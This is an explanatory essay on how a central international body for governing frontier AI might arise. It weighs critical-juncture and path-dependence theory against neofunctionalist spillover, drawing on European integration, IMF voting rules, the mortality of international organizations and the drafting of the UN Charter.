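# Critical junctures, path dependence and spillover: how a central international body for AI could come about

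## The question, the two theories and the European case in outline

Political scientists have two main accounts of how strong international institutions come about. Historical institutionalism holds that short periods of upheaval produce institutions that then resist change. Neofunctionalism, which scholars developed while watching the European Community grow, holds that cooperation on one task creates pressure for cooperation on the next. The difference matters to anyone who wants governments to set up a central body for artificial intelligence (AI). If institutions grow task by task, it makes sense to start with something modest, such as a shared system for reporting AI accidents, and build on it. If they emerge from rare periods of upheaval, years of modest steps may achieve little, and it makes more sense to prepare a plan and a coalition for when governments are willing to create a central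 body in one step.

### What a central AI body would do, and how to measure its strength

An institution here means a lasting set of rules, with or without an organization that applies them. A central AI governance body would include both the rules and the organization. It would set standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These standards could cover how developers must test a model and which results should stop a release. The body would also verify that developers and states keep to the standards, and convene states to agree on common measures. In a stronger version, it could make decisions that bind states. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for some of these functions at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026. The head of OpenAI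 asked for common standards for measuring capabilities, and the head of Anthropic asked for evaluation and verification systems that states could use.

No central international body for AI exists as of December 2026. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). The UN has a scientific panel and a governance dialogue, which *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes as bodies for assessing evidence and building shared agreement. In November, the Secretary-General was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a risk framework (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

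Discussions of what such a body could do often use four terms from international politics. Sovereignty is a state's claim to the final say over its own affairs. Delegation happens when states hand a task or a decision to another body. That body has supranational authority if its decisions bind member states even when one of them objects. A veto is a single member's power to stop a decision, and a unanimity rule gives every member a veto.

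An international body's strength depends on at least four things. The first is its scope, the range of subjects on which it may act. The second is its delegated authority, which is what it may decide on those subjects without asking its members for consent. The third is its membership. For frontier AI, the number of member states matters less than whether the few states that host the leading developers join. The fourth is its means of enforcement against a state or company that ignores it, which range from publishing the breach to imposing fines.

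A body can be strong on one of these and very weak on another. The League of Nations, the peace organization that states founded after the First World War, had a wide remit and many members. Spinelli and Rossi (1941), in *The Manifesto of Ventotene*, called it useless and even harmful because it claimed to guarantee international law while having no force to impose its decisions and fully respecting its members' sovereignty.

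The European Coal and Steel Community, the earliest of the organizations that became the European Union, had nearly the opposite profile. The French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed it in a speech reproduced in full in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*. His plan covered two industries and had France and West Germany at its core, with membership open to other countries. A High Authority of independent persons appointed by the governments would run the scheme, and its decisions would be enforceable in the member countries, subject to appeal. Negotiators then added a Council of Ministers as a counterweight. Kaiser (2024), in *Federalism in the European Parliament*, notes that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg wanted the Council so that France and Germany could not dominate the new organization.

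The Coal and Steel Community, which people cite as a model of starting small, was small in scope and membership but took a larger step in authority than most international organizations ever have. The UN's panel and dialogue on AI look more like the League, with a broad subject, a worldwide membership and no power to order anything. Anyone who recommends "small steps" for AI therefore has to say whether the steps should be small in scope, membership or authority.

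### The two theories

Historical institutionalism explains institutions by the timing and order of past events. It developed in comparative politics, where scholars wanted to know why countries ended up with different regimes and party systems. Its precursors include Barrington Moore's 1966 book on the social origins of dictatorship and democracy and the 1967 essay in which Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced European party systems back to decisions at a few turning points. In the 1980s the economists Paul David and Brian Arthur showed how a technology with an early lead can keep it, and Paul Pierson brought that reasoning into political science in 2000. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) state the causal claim that decisions made during a critical juncture close off alternatives and lead to institutions that reinforce themselves. A critical juncture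 is a short period in which choices are unusually open and have lasting effects. It is followed by path dependence, in which early steps make it harder to change course later. Capoccia and Kelemen define junctures by their contingency, meaning that events could have gone otherwise and that the decisions of a few key actors mattered more than they would in ordinary times. They also complain that scholars had studied the long stable periods closely but had hardly studied the junctures.

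Neofunctionalism has narrower origins. Ernst Haas and Leon Lindberg developed it in the late 1950s and early 1960s in response to the Coal and Steel Community and its successor, the European Economic Community. As *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) describes it, the theory starts from the interdependence of tasks. Governments that place coal and steel under a common authority but keep transport policy national soon find that the arrangement works badly, because coal and ore have to cross borders smoothly. Making the first common task work then requires adding another. Haas and Lindberg called this pressure spillover. They expected more pressure to come from national elites who had come to see the common institutions as the place to solve their problems, and from the officials of those institutions, who had an interest in a larger mandate.

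The two founders disagreed about where the process leads. Haas defined integration as a shift of loyalties, expectations and political activity towards a new centre, ending in a new political community on top of the old ones. Lindberg defined it more cautiously, as a process in which states give up the desire and ability to make policy independently of each other, and either decide jointly or delegate decisions to central organs. Political actors shift their expectations to the new centre, but his definition leaves out loyalties and any end point. Lindberg's version is more useful for AI, because a body that inspects data centres or sets testing standards can do its work without anybody's loyalty.

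Niemann and Schmitter, who are sympathetic to neofunctionalism, accept the criticism that it cannot explain how integration begins. It applies only once a first organization exists. Historical institutionalism mainly explains how such an organization is founded and why it lasts. A single case can therefore fit both theories, with a founding in a crisis and growth by spillover afterwards. Their predictions differ for the periods between crises. Neofunctionalism predicts that a modest body will gain tasks in quiet times because its existing tasks require it, whereas the critical-juncture view predicts that the body will stay roughly as its founders left it until the next upheaval.

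### Federalists against Monnet

Advocates of a united Europe had a version of this argument in the 1940s, before either theory existed. One side, the federalists, wanted a constitutional founding, an act that creates a federation with its own government above the member states. Their best-known text is the manifesto that Altiero Spinelli and Ernesto Rossi drafted in 1941 on Ventotene, the Italian island where the Fascist regime had interned them.

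Spinelli and Rossi argued that war follows from the existence of sovereign states side by side, since each feels threatened by the strength of the others. They expected Germany's defeat to leave this cause in place but to bring a "brief, intense period of general crises" in which people would be open to new political forms. The old elites would use the same period to rebuild the national states, appealing above all to patriotism, and the rivalries and armies would then return. Spinelli and Rossi concluded that federation had to come before every other reform, and that the movement for it needed its leaders, programme and first measures ready before the crisis began.

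The manifesto also treats democratic procedure as a dead weight in a revolutionary crisis, and calls for a revolutionary party to rule by dictatorship until a new democracy has grown up around it. Later summaries tend to soften this. Julian Bergmann and Arne Niemann (2015), whom the teaching compilation *Theories of the European Integration* quotes at length, present the manifesto as a call for a broad popular movement to put pressure on elites, but in the text itself the masses are waiting for guidance.

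Jean Monnet, the French official who became the first president of the High Authority, took a different approach. CVCE's *The Schuman Declaration* records that he and a few close colleagues wrote the ninth and final draft of Schuman's speech on 6 May 1950, three days before Schuman delivered it. The Schuman Declaration reads, "Europe will not be made all at once, or according to a single plan." It would be built through concrete achievements that create de facto solidarity, so France proposed to act on "one limited but decisive point". Niemann and Schmitter observe that Monnet had grasped the importance of functional spillover before academics named it.

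The two camps wanted much the same outcome. Schuman's speech calls the pooling of coal and steel a first step towards a European federation, and the Martens Centre's *The Four ‘Classical Federalisms’* also counts Monnet as a federalist, of a technocratic kind. They disagreed about the order of steps and about what would make the new institutions legitimate. According to Kaiser, Monnet's approach prioritised the quality of the policies the institutions produced, while Spinelli cared first about the democratic structures through which people could express their wishes.

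Each side had a fair complaint about the other. *Theories of the European Integration* gives the usual objection to the federalists, again from Bergmann and Niemann, that they focused on the end product and said little about how to reach it. *Jean Monnet, His Life and Work*, an account on a federalist movement's own site, gives the federalist reply that pooling a few sectors hid the fact that governments did not intend to cede sovereignty over the fundamental ones, currency and defence. This criticism has held up better for defence, which remains mostly in national hands, than for currency, since many member states gave up their own some fifty years after Schuman spoke. The same account concedes that long struggles over reform persuaded federalists to see the gradual and constitutional methods as complementary.

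Most governments preferred neither approach. *The role of Altiero Spinelli on the path towards European Union* (Lugarini, 2016) describes a third position, confederalism, in which states cooperate as fully as they can but decide by unanimity and keep their full sovereignty. This position prevailed at the Congress of Europe in The Hague in May 1948, the first major gathering of the European movement, two years before Monnet's method displaced it. An AI body could also take this form, as a forum in which every state keeps its veto.

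### European integration in dates

Kaiser and Lugarini supply most of the dates in this outline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Schuman proposes a common authority for coal and steel on 9 May. |
| 1951–52 | Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands create the Coal and Steel Community. |
| 1952–54 | The six plan a European Defence Community and, with it, a European Political Community with an elected parliament. Both projects die when the French National Assembly halts ratification on 30 August 1954. |
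| 1957–58 | The six sign the Rome treaties, which create the European Economic Community and Euratom, a community for atomic energy. Both start work on 1 January 1958. |
| 1965–66 | France leaves its chair in the Council empty. The Luxembourg Compromise ends the boycott and gives each member an informal veto. |
| 1973 | Britain, Denmark and Ireland join. |
| 1979 | Citizens elect the European Parliament directly for the first time. |
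| 1984 | The Parliament adopts Spinelli's draft treaty for a European Union by 237 votes to 31. The member states never ratify it. |
| 1986–87 | Governments sign the Single European Act, which commits them to a single market and extends majority voting. It takes effect on 1 July 1987. |
| 1992 | Governments sign the Maastricht Treaty, which founds the European Union, introduces European citizenship and sets the course for a single currency. |
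| 1999 | Eleven states adopt the euro. |
| 2005–09 | French and Dutch voters reject a Constitutional Treaty in 2005. The Lisbon Treaty of 2007 takes its place and enters into force in 2009. |
| From 2010 | In the euro crisis several euro states lose affordable access to credit. Members create a permanent rescue fund and later a common bank supervisor. |

Two of the four measures clearly increased. Scope grew from two industries to trade, money and bank supervision, and membership grew from six states to twenty-seven. Delegated authority both expanded and contracted. The Treaty of Rome provided for a change to majority voting in the Council, the Luxembourg Compromise blocked it for two decades, and the Single European Act partly restored it. Even Spinelli's draft treaty of 1984 kept a national veto for a ten-year transition. Kaiser writes that Spinelli hoped hesitant governments would come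 to see the advantages of majority voting. Enforcement has relied on courts and fines throughout, and the European army that the 1941 manifesto called for was never created.

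## Path dependence: why early institutional choices are hard to reverse

The Luxembourg Compromise held back majority voting for two decades, although it was never part of a treaty. Historical institutionalists explain such persistence by path dependence. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) argues for a strict sense of the term, in which each step in one direction makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because switching to a once-plausible alternative keeps getting harder. Economists call this increasing returns. People often use "path dependence" more loosely, to mean only that earlier events affect later ones, which hardly anyone would deny. If increasing returns go far enough, the result is lock-in, in which an arrangement persists although the actors would not choose it if they were starting over.

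### Where increasing returns come from

Pierson takes his list of causes from Arthur's work on technologies, which names set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. A factory or an inspectorate costs a great deal before it produces anything, but once somebody has paid for it, each further use is cheap. People who run a complex system also learn to run it better, and much of what they learn is useless elsewhere. Coordination effects arise when a choice becomes more valuable as others make it too. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway track gauge, which is more valuable the more connecting lines use it. Expectations matter because people who fear being stuck with the losing standard pick the one they think will win, which helps it to win.

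An international testing standard for AI models would probably be hard to replace, for four reasons. Governments would pay to build laboratories, inspectors would improve with practice, developers would save money by running one set of tests for every market, and states that expected the standard to spread would adopt it early. A later standard would have to be enough of an improvement to outweigh these advantages.

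According to Pierson, the economic historian Douglass North argued that the same four causes apply to institutions, and most strongly to groups of institutions that have grown up around one another. People adapt to whatever the rules reward, and North observed that they will invest in becoming good pirates if the rules reward piracy.

### The urn and the adoption model

Pierson illustrates path dependence with the Pólya urn, a standard mathematical model. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

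If the urn holds *r* red balls out of *n*, the chance of drawing red is *r/n*. The expected share of red after the next draw is then

(*r/n*) × (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1) + (1 − *r/n*) × *r*/(*n* + 1) = *r/n*

The best forecast of the final share is therefore always the present share, so a draw changes the forecast by as much as it changes the present share. If *r* of the *n* balls are red, a red draw brings the share of red to (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1) and a blue draw brings it to *r*/(*n* + 1), a difference of 1/(*n* + 1). On the first draw, with two balls in the urn, the expected final share of red becomes either 67 or 33 percent, a difference of 33 percentage points. Once the urn holds 100 balls, the colour of the next one makes a difference of about one point. The rule for drawing stays the same throughout, and later draws matter less only because the urn holds more balls.

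An early lead in this urn is valuable but far from decisive. If the first ball drawn is red, red still has a one in four chance of ending up in the minority. The urn also does not tend towards a single winning colour. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so red finishes above 99 percent in only one run in a hundred. Neither colour tends to take over because the chance of drawing red equals red's share. An urn that is 60 percent red receives red balls 60 percent of the time, which on average keeps it at 60 percent. Pierson concedes in a footnote that models with only two stable outcomes are probably closer to many social processes.

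*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes a market that tips toward one technology. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. There are two types of adopter, with opposite preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one type values technology A at 10 and B at 8, the other type has the reverse preference, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. At first everyone follows their own preference. But if chance gives A a lead of more than 20 adopters, that lead is worth more than 2, so even people who would otherwise prefer B choose A. From then on, every newcomer adds to the lead. With enough arrivals, one technology is certain to gain such a lead, but nobody can know beforehand which.

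In the same example, correction gets more expensive over time. When A leads by 40, a subsidy of just over 2 per person is enough to win back B's natural supporters. When A leads by 100, the subsidy must exceed 8. Arthur concluded that the winning technology may not be the more efficient one, that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge it, and that expectations about later adopters can strengthen the lock-in.

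### The objection that costly lock-in is rare

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1995 that path dependence matters less than it seems. They argued that a bad path is inefficient only if there was, or is, a feasible way to improve on it. If people did the best they could with what they knew, they may regret the outcome, but it was not inefficient. Liebowitz and Margolis called the inefficient kind "remediable" path dependence and thought markets mostly prevent it. An investor who sees that a technology will be superior in the long run can buy the patent, bear the early losses and collect the gains later. Other critics deny that a superior technology lost in the best-known cases, such as those of the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video recorder.

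Pierson accepts that the argument has considerable merit when firms are choosing products. It is weaker where the gains go mostly to outsiders, as when one firm's presence makes a district more attractive to the next. It hardly applies to institutions, because nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital on the long-run benefits of a better treaty. Far-sighted capital markets themselves depend on laws that somebody had to establish first. Pierson also points out that mistakes no one could have avoided still help to explain why societies look as they do.

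He does concede that remediability is probably the right standard for policy, because knowing that lock-in exists does little to help a government that cannot recognise a bad path in advance. For instance, a warning against locking in a poor AI body gives little guidance until someone can say which designs are poor.

### Why politics is harder to reverse than a market

Pierson bases much of his case for path dependence in politics on the difficulty of leaving political institutions. An employee with a bad boss can look for another job, but people who dislike a law remain bound by it. Political institutions that perform badly seldom lose their clients to rivals. Officials have no equivalent of prices by which to judge that an agency is failing, and the results of a decision may take years to appear. People also tend to fit new information to beliefs they already hold, so mistaken ideas about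 politics can last as long as the institutions.

Political rewards often go entirely to the winner, so supporters and donors move towards whoever looks likely to succeed, and organizations that get through this early stage tend to last. Pierson's evidence is the sociologist Theda Skocpol's count of the 58 American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than one percent of the population (half that for single-sex groups). In the late 1990s, 26 were still above that threshold. This is better evidence that such organizations survive for a long time than that they are permanent, although those that fell below the threshold may still have been large.

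Politicians' short time horizons also make early choices hard to reverse, because they bear the burden of switching now while their successors get the benefits. In 1981, Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, refused to spend political capital on the long-term financing of pensions, which he called "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010".

Founders also deliberately make institutions hard to change. They may require unanimity or a supermajority for changes because they expect their opponents to hold office one day, or because they need to make their promises credible. These rules protect good and bad arrangements alike. They also often make agreement possible, since a state may join only because the others cannot rewrite the terms afterwards.

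Governments do have an advantage over markets because they can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric units, which he regards as a modest case because the cost of switching was low and the main problem was getting people to do it at the same time.

### Power, legitimacy, function and backlash

Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, added to the list of reasons institutions last. Thelen (2013) summarises his scheme as four kinds of explanation: utility, function, power and legitimacy. The utility explanation, like Arthur's, is that people stay with an institution because they would lose more than they gained by leaving. The functional explanation is that an institution lasts because a wider system depends on what it does. Power explains persistence when those who benefit are strong enough to block change, even if most others would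 gain from it, and legitimacy explains it when people regard the institution as right or take it for granted.

Each mechanism implies a different way to change the institution. Cheaper alternatives weaken an institution that lasts because it is useful, but until the balance of power shifts, they don't affect one that lasts because powerful actors support it. Thelen also notes that Mahoney draws on the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who observed that the causes that create an institution may differ from those that maintain it. States might create a body out of fear after an accident, and it might survive because its inspectors have become useful or because one large member likes its voting rules.

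Mahoney also described path dependence without reinforcement. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes him contrasting self-reinforcing sequences with reactive sequences, in which each event helps cause the next. An early step in a reactive sequence can matter because it provokes resistance, as the Treaty of Rome's timetable for majority voting provoked the French boycott. Mahoney uses the term path dependence only for sequences that start from contingent events, meaning events that prior conditions cannot explain.

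### Votes in the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to states in financial trouble, is a clear international case of persistence through power. A member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the share of the Fund's capital it subscribes. Changing quotas takes 85 percent of the votes, and amending the Fund's Articles of Agreement takes the same percentage plus the support of three-fifths of the members. The United States holds about 16.5 percent of the votes, so it can block either change alone. China holds slightly less than Japan, which has about 6.1 percent, even though China's economy is several times the size of Japan's.

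The IMF's original Articles required 80 percent of the vote for an amendment. Members raised the threshold to 85 percent in a revision that took effect in 1978, as the American voting share was falling towards the level at which the United States would have lost its veto under the old rule. Pierson describes this kind of feedback as a general pattern in which actors with authority use it to change the rules in ways that preserve their authority.

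Voting shares at the International Monetary Fund change slowly. In 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to shift quota shares towards emerging economies, but the reform took effect only in January 2016, after the United States Congress approved it. It raised China's voting share from under 4 percent to about 6 percent and left the American veto intact. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50 percent increase in quotas in proportion to existing holdings, which leaves members' relative positions unchanged.

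Liebowitz and Margolis's test does not fit this case well. They ask whether a feasible alternative would have been more efficient, but the dispute at the IMF is over how much influence each member has. The United States would choose the current arrangement again, but many other members would not. They cannot change it without American consent, much as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto the removal of their own veto.

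### How often international organizations die

International organizations disappear more often than these arguments suggest. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) studied 561 bodies that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She excluded bodies that other international organizations had created. By 2015, 218 of the 561, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist. These 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within two decades of their founding.

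The figure depends heavily on what counts as a death. Members dissolved 58 organizations outright, 48 were inactive for at least ten years, and four expired with their treaties. Another 61 had a formal successor, and 40 merged with other bodies or were absorbed by them. The League of Nations counts as a death, although the UN took over several of its functions. Excluding successions and mergers lowers the rate to about a fifth. Even that lower figure includes the Coal and Steel Community, whose treaty ran out in 2002, long after its members had built the European Union around it. The lower figure is the fairer test of a theory about lasting rules, because rules can outlive the organization that applies them.

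The timing of the deaths fits historical institutionalism quite well. In the 1930s, 25 percent of existing organizations died, and in the 1940s, 29 percent did. The rate was only 5 percent in the 1980s, then rose to 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, also identifies outside shocks as a leading factor.

Organizations are also most likely to die in their first three decades, and the risk levels off at around fifty years. Increasing returns would produce this pattern, since a young organization has had little time to build up expertise or a circle of people who depend on it. Selection would produce it too, if weak organizations die early and sturdier ones survive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that age may stand in for other differences between organizations, and her data do not show which explanation is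 right.

Some kinds of organization last much better than others. Over the two centuries, European regional bodies were about seven times as likely to die as global ones, and technical bodies were less likely to die than economic ones. Of the 47 organizations that existed on the eve of the First World War, 16 died during it or within about a decade of the peace. Those 16 included both security organizations but only two of the 19 technical ones. The organizations that survived had an average of 14 members at the start of the war, compared with seven for those that died. Coordination effects could explain that gap, although successful organizations may simply attract more members.

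*The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major bodies die at considerably lower rates than minor ones, though 21 major bodies have died since 1815. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but that the exit of a regional hegemon is associated with survival. Many hegemons later return, often after reforms.

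An organization can also survive while achieving very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 economic organizations between 1948 and 2013, all of which had a secretariat or headquarters and aimed at free trade among their members. She coded an organization as dead in any year when the *Yearbook of International Organizations* omitted it or listed it as inactive, and as a zombie if it was active but its members traded less with one another than their size, distance and other basic characteristics would predict. In her sample, about 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

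The zombie organizations are better evidence for lock-in than the living ones, because they persist without making progress towards their purpose. But the measure is rough, since trade can fall short for reasons no secretariat controls, and an organization that has moved on to other work may look like a failure. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, liberalised little trade but became an effective peacekeeping organization. Gray's policy brief of August 2026 treats change as a separate category, alongside life, stagnation, and decline or death, and compares each organization's activity with its own past level.

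Gray's account of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a trade organization, shows how a small early decision can hamper an organization decades later. CARICOM's founders put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to acknowledge the role of the country's prime minister, Forbes Burnham, in creating it. Guyana was then about as prosperous as its neighbours, but conditions in Georgetown later worsened. A review CARICOM commissioned in 2012 found that the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts.

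## Critical junctures: when large institutional change becomes possible

Path dependence explains why CARICOM's secretariat stayed in Georgetown, but not when governments are free to choose something different. Historical institutionalists explain that with the idea of a critical juncture, which is useful only if people can tell a critical juncture from an ordinary crisis.

### What makes a period critical

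Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome of interest than before or afterwards. The outcome concerns a particular institution, which they call the unit of analysis and which may be a single organization, a policy or a whole political regime. Many institutions come through a national upheaval unchanged, and an institution can also face a juncture in an otherwise quiet year. A claim that 2026 was a critical juncture for AI therefore needs to name the rule or body whose future was open.

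Choices matter more during a critical juncture because the usual economic, ideological and organizational constraints have loosened. The outcomes are contingent, as Capoccia and Kelemen stress, but not random, because powerful people choose among options that earlier conditions still limit. In Arthur's adoption model, by contrast, a technology wins through many small choices by people who have no power over one another. Arthur used the same reasoning to explain how drivers might settle on one side of the road, but Capoccia and Kelemen point out that governments often made that decision. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe.

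The period must also be short compared with the effects it sets off. A decade of decisions could be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one that arrives the following year. Absolute length also matters, because the longer a juncture lasts, the more likely old constraints are to return or new ones to appear. Capoccia and Kelemen exclude cases in which slow pressures build up until they pass a threshold. The change may then be sudden, but there was no short period in which a decision was especially likely to alter the result.

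### Measuring how critical a juncture was

Historians often disagree about which of two periods mattered more. Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures for comparing such claims. The probability jump is the rise in the probability of the outcome, from its lowest point just before or during the juncture to its level at the end. Temporal leverage is the duration of the effects divided by the duration of the juncture. They combine the two in a score:

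(*P*₁ − *P*₀)/(1 − ln *P*₁) × ln(*T*₁/*T*₀)

*P*₀ is the outcome's lowest probability and *P*₁ its probability at the end of the juncture. *T*₀ is the length of the juncture and *T*₁ the time from its end to the outcome. The first denominator gives more weight to junctures that leave the outcome nearly certain. The natural logarithm, ln, keeps very old events from scoring highest merely because they are old. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.33 on the first part of the formula, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores 0.05. Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect anyone to calculate real scores, because nobody can assign exact probabilities to history. They mean the formula to show what people in an argument disagree about.

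Capoccia and Kelemen apply the idea to European law. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome lets national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official suggested the procedure, and the governments that accepted it did not foresee its effects. It brought the Court a steady flow of cases and gave national judges an ally in domestic disputes. In its more famous rulings of 1963 and 1964, the Court held that individuals could rely on European law in national courts and that this law overrode national law. Capoccia and Kelemen rate those rulings as less critical, because the Court had a constant motive to make them and could have done so later. The doctrines also took until 1979 to become established across the Community. If that whole period is the juncture, it lasted 16 years, and the 28 years from its end to Capoccia and Kelemen's publication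 were less than twice as long.

The veto in the UN Charter has far more temporal leverage. Officials from the leading Allied powers began drafting the Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in August 1944, and fifty states signed it in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, about ten months later. It gives each of the five permanent members of the Security Council a veto over the Council's substantive decisions, and they still have it 81 years later. That is 972 months, or about 97 times as long as the founding took. Choosing different start and end dates for the founding gives very different ratios.

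| Period taken as the juncture | Length | Ratio to 81 years | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yalta conference, February 1945, where the three main Allied leaders agreed the voting formula | 8 days | about 3,700 | 8.2 |
| San Francisco conference, April to June 1945 | 2 months | about 490 | 6.2 |
| Dumbarton Oaks to the signing, August 1944 to June 1945 | 10 months | about 97 | 4.6 |
| Atlantic Charter, a British-American statement of war aims, to the signing, August 1941 to June 1945 | 46 months | about 21 | 3.1 |

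The ratio also depends on which outcome is measured. The Council had 11 members until an amendment enlarged it to 15 in 1965, so for its size the legacy lasted 20 years and the ratio is 24. The veto's ratio was 12 in 1955 and rises every year that the veto remains in place.

Although the ten months of drafting had high leverage, they were more critical for the veto's extent than for its existence. The United States and the Soviet Union had both insisted on a veto before drafting started, so the probability of having one was already high and could not rise much. Its extent was more open. Soviet negotiators wanted permanent members to keep the veto even in disputes to which they were parties. Under the Yalta formula, a permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but may veto enforcement, even against itself. At San Francisco the Soviet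 delegation claimed a veto over whether the Council could discuss a dispute at all, and gave way in June only after an American envoy had appealed to Stalin. Australia proposed to exempt peaceful settlement from the veto altogether and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

### What opens a juncture and what decides it

In *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, Soifer (2010) distinguishes two kinds of cause at work in critical junctures. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on what people can do. Productive conditions produce the particular outcome while those constraints are loose. By 1944 the war had discredited the League of Nations and weakened American opposition to joining a successor, which made a new organization possible. The State Department's drafts and the agreement among the main Allied powers determined its form.

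If a crisis brings only permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on change, the old arrangement stays in place. A detailed plan is also of little use while the constraints hold, and the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, can be read as an example. The size of a shock is therefore not enough to predict a new institution.

The same shock can also send countries in different directions, because decisions made during it combine with differences that existed before it. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons, whose work Capoccia discusses in *Critical Junctures*, call these earlier differences critical antecedents. After a serious AI accident, for example, a government that already employed people able to test models might ask for international inspections, while one without them might ban a product.

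Capoccia accepts that such conditions set the range of options, but he objects to accounts that leave out the politics between the conditions and the result. Demands for reform of the British Parliament dated from the mid-eighteenth century and rose and fell in intensity for decades. Thomas Ertman attributes the Reform Act of 1832 to a few years of political dealings, and above all to personal choices by the Tory leaders Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. Political choices can also produce a result that nobody wanted. Stathis Kalyvas found that the Catholic Church and conservative politicians both opposed creating confessional (religion-based) parties, but their separate responses to anticlerical liberals in the late nineteenth century produced such parties in several European countries anyway. France had the supposedly right conditions, but no such party emerged there.

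Founding an institution also involves a dispute over what went wrong. Capoccia cites Mark Blyth's argument that the causes of an economic crisis are not self-evident, so powerful groups compete to define the crisis and then propose institutions that fit their definition. In the 1970s, business groups persuaded others that they would benefit from fighting inflation. People can dispute the causes of AI accidents in a similar way. If governments blame one developer's negligence, they may think a fine is enough, but an international inspectorate makes more sense if they conclude that no state can oversee developers alone.

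### The European Defence Community as a near miss

Critical junctures can end without change. Capoccia and Kelemen call these cases near misses and warn that leaving them out biases research, because scholars then compare only cases where reform succeeded. Their formula uses the lowest probability during the juncture because an old arrangement may come close to collapse and then recover, and comparing its position only before and after would miss the danger.

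The European Defence Community is a good example. War broke out in Korea in June 1950, and in September the United States asked its European allies to accept West German troops. Few French politicians were willing to see a German national army five years after the war and the occupation of France had ended. In October the French prime minister, René Pleven, put forward a plan, drafted with Monnet's help, for a European army that would include German units under common institutions. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed a treaty in May 1952. West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified it, while Italy waited for France.

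Successive French governments put off the vote because their coalitions were divided. Meanwhile the pressure eased, as Stalin died in March 1953 and an armistice stopped the fighting in Korea that July. In August 1954 a new prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, asked the other five for changes to the treaty and failed to get what he wanted. On 30 August the National Assembly voted 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that set the treaty aside without a full debate on its merits.

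Change had clearly been possible. Six governments had signed a complete text, four parliaments had approved it, and 28 deputies could have defeated the motion by switching sides. It is harder to say whether an earlier vote would have succeeded. The treaty's supporters could argue that the fear of war was stronger in 1952, but governments delayed partly because they doubted they had a majority, and those doubts may have been right from the start. The 46 months between Pleven's proposal and the vote gave old constraints more time to return than the ten months it took to draft the Charter.

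Here too, whether the four years brought major change depends on the unit of analysis. The plan for a common army failed, but West Germany's armed forces changed greatly. The country joined NATO in May 1955 and built the national army that Pleven had tried to prevent.

### Recognising a juncture before it is over

The main objection to the theory of critical junctures is that scholars recognise them only in retrospect. Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman (2024), in *Experiments about institutions*, explain that researchers therefore select cases in which institutions changed, and arrive too late to run experiments or to study what people believed at the time. Those beliefs matter because people often support a new institution only if they expect others to do so. The problem is worse for governments, because the theory cannot help them decide when to act if only a lasting result can identify a juncture.

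A widely used test in Hogan (2019), *The Critical Juncture Concept's Evolving Capacity to Explain Policy Change*, requires change to be significant, swift and enduring. The test's weakness is that an observer can judge size and speed fairly soon but has to wait to learn whether the change endures. Hogan also notes that continuity or incremental change follows most crises, so it would usually be wrong to call a crisis a critical juncture as soon as it occurs.

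Capoccia and Kelemen avoid part of the problem by defining a juncture by the choices that were open. Researchers can test for these with counterfactuals, by asking what would have happened if someone had decided differently. They should change as little of the record as possible, choose options that leaders considered and narrowly rejected, and stop tracing the consequences before other causes take over. Henry Turner's history of January 1933 in Germany meets this standard. He concludes that about a dozen men were free to choose, and that a military regime was a real alternative to Hitler. The army could have kept order, many of its officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi vote was falling. However, Turner relied largely on documents that earlier researchers didn't have, so a newspaper reader in 1933 could not have run his test.

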